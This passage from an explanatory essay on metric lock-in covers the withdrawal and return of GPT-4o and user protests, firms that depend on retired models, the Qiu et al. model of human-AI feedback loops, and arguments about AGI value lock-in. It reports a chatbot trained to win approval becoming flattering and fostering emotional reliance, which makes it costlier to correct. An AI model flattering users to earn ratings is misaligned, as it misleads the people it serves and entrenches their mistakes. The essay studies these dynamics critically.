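Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's users would be better off if it didn't exist, but only 48% of Instagram's. The students also had to imagine a mass deactivation that might never happen, and participants in the Instagram survey put its chances at about 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues published the work in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 with the same main finding.

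The study describes an obstacle that Nguyen's advice can't remove. A student could ask "Is this the game you really want to be playing?", answer no, and still be right to stay on a platform until other students leave. The study doesn't separate likes and follower counts from the platforms' other features, so it isn't a direct test of what keeps people attached to a metric.

Someone who can remove the metric for everyone at once, as GitHub did with its streak counters, can free people from a trap like this. Leaving as a group could also work, but the group has to be the people who consult the metric. About 60 law schools left the *U.S. News* ranking at about the same time, and it survived because applicants, donors and employers could still consult it. If those readers had lost interest, the schools' data would hardly have helped the ranking.

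### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had no warning, and many complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's personality (MacRumors, 2025, *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5*).

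The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. His post, which Willison reproduced, added that the company would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. On 12 August Altman announced a fuller return, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reported that all paying users got GPT-4o back as a standard option and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

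OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old one each day. That percentage understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because only people with a paid plan could choose it. Wu also notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

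The people who protested had two main reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

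Many also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights and fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the others. Lai found few people talking about moving to a different service. A rival's chatbot is no use to someone who believes their companion exists only in one company's model.

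Wu followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Because the posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and from people who had joined a campaign, they show why some users resisted the change but not how common resistance was.

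GPT-5 was meant to be a correction for at least some of these people. OpenAI had presented it as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and several wrongful death lawsuits mention the older model, according to Entrepreneur. The people most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to oppose its removal, and the model may have harmed some of them. Their praise for it is a little like the vampires' testimony in Paul's example, because months of talking to an agreeable chatbot may have changed what they want from a conversation.

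But it would be wrong to dismiss all of them on these grounds. Someone can have good reasons to want a warm tone or a familiar writing partner, and losing either can harm them. People also protest when OpenAI retires models not known for flattery. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that in November 2026 users called the model's coming retirement "painful" and said its replacement was worse. Much of the resistance may simply come from having to give up something familiar.

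Shortly before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a few users were building their own versions and using the original to train them, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights as an archive, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). OpenAI would not have to run the model, but users' attachment to a hosted model would then have led to copies that nobody could take back.

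### Businesses that depend on the old model

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, other companies' products could still use it through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the API too, on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this was three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises at least six for such models.

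A business has to find every place where its software calls the old model, including old settings saved in a database. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less for the same amount of text, but by default it reasons before it answers, which can raise the total cost, slow responses and break older code. Versions of GPT-4o that customers fine-tuned will stop working on the same day, and Digital Matters says OpenAI will have no base model left on which to repeat the fine-tuning.

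These businesses needn't have liked GPT-4o, or even thought about what it was trained to do. On hearing of the retirements in February, an engineer named Patel asked on Microsoft's support forum whether its copies of the models would be retired too, because "I need to switch it before my prod [live product] goes down". OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations whose work relies on an older model can keep certain ones for a limited period.

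Businesses can even come to depend on a fault. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to be blunt because the model is too flattering. If the developer then trains the flattery out, the same instruction might make the chatbot rude. The shop would have been better off if the developer had corrected the model before the shop added the instruction.

The developer may also come to rely on the fault if it brings in money. Suppose 500 subscribers would cancel their $20-a-month plans if the developer withdrew a flattering model in its first week. Keeping the model is then worth $10,000 a month. If 50,000 subscribers would cancel a year later, keeping it is worth $1 million a month. A chatbot trained to earn users' approval is likely to attract subscribers who approve of it, so the training raises the cost of correcting the chatbot.

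The evidence that this affected GPT-4o is suggestive but thin. OpenAI brought the model back while people were cancelling subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*) and made it available only to paying users. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. But that was almost a year before the flattering update, and people may have wanted to try a more capable model. Nobody has published figures on how much revenue depends on flattery. Users' reliance on GPT-4o also delayed its removal from ChatGPT by only about six months and didn't prevent it.

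### People and AI systems that hold each other in place

A metric-driven AI system could keep people attached to a metric, while their choices keep the system pursuing it. Suppose many of a chatbot's users judge their evenings by their step counts and give a thumbs-up to plans with a long walk. Training on those ratings leads the chatbot to suggest long walks to everyone. Some people who never counted steps start to think of a good evening as an active one, and they too rate walks highly. If the developers retrain the chatbot to suggest fewer walks, further training on users' ratings pushes it back toward suggesting them. And if a few users stop counting steps, the chatbot still recommends walks to them.

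Ammann argues that AI could make such a state harder to escape by strengthening the narrowing of attention that Nguyen describes. For example, a person checking job applications against a company's list of criteria may find someone who meets none of them but would obviously be good at the job, and realise that the list is wrong. An AI system built to score applications against the list would pass over that applicant more reliably than a person would, so the company would miss the experience that might have led it to revise its criteria. Ammann adds that AI systems will spread this effect to more areas of life, including how people choose hobbies and friends.

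One objection is that the problem comes from how the company uses AI, not from AI itself. Human recruiters can follow a checklist just as rigidly, and a company could ask a language model to pick out promising applicants whom the checklist would reject. Ammann allows for this, saying that people may be able to state their values explicitly while improving their ability to find errors by some other means. The argument is about what tends to happen if nobody makes that effort. How often it happens is an empirical question that the hiring example can't settle.

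*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how people and an AI system could confirm each other's mistakes. In the model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person regularly gets their own evidence. The AI system learns from the people's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁. The people then learn from the AI system's answer, giving it a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

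The trouble is that the AI system's answer already contains each person's own belief, but they treat it as independent evidence. They become more confident, the AI system learns from their greater confidence, and they hear it back again. Each round trip multiplies this second-hand confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, second-hand confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. At 1.1, that confidence is about 117 times as large after 50 round trips. People's initial errors soon outweigh anything they could learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will then never settle on the truth. If the result is 1 or less, the group eventually will. With 101 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to keep the group from settling on the truth.

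That low threshold depends on the AI system giving each person the same weight however many people there are. If it takes an average instead, so that λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1), the formula reduces to λ₂, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also say that their model leaves out forces such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

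They looked for signs of the loop in about a year of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from a data set covering 167,062 users. If the loop exists, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages should become less varied, especially after OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. Variety did fall over time among messages to GPT-4, but it rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

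The researchers call this early evidence because something else could have changed at the same time and they ran no experiment on real people. A fall in variety also doesn't show that any population has become unable to change its mind. The study does give developers a reason to check whether their users' ratings are still an independent guide.

The most extreme claim about permanence comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future. They argue it would also be feasible to build institutions run by AGI that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

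Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors reinterpret what they were told. Software can avoid this drift because a computer can compare copies and repair errors. Exact copying lets developers restore an old checkpoint, but it could also let an institution reset any AI system that began to question the aims of the institution's founders. If those aims included a crude metric, the metric might last as long as the institution.

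But a perfectly preserved statement of values has no effect unless an AI system reliably pursues it, and the gap between proxy and learned objectives shows how hard that is to arrange. The institution would also have to stay strong enough to defeat every rival, and its founders would have to want their values fixed. Founders with that much power could instead decide to preserve their successors' ability to change course. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, and describes its main discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues defend the idea more fully, but they argue only that lock-in is feasible.
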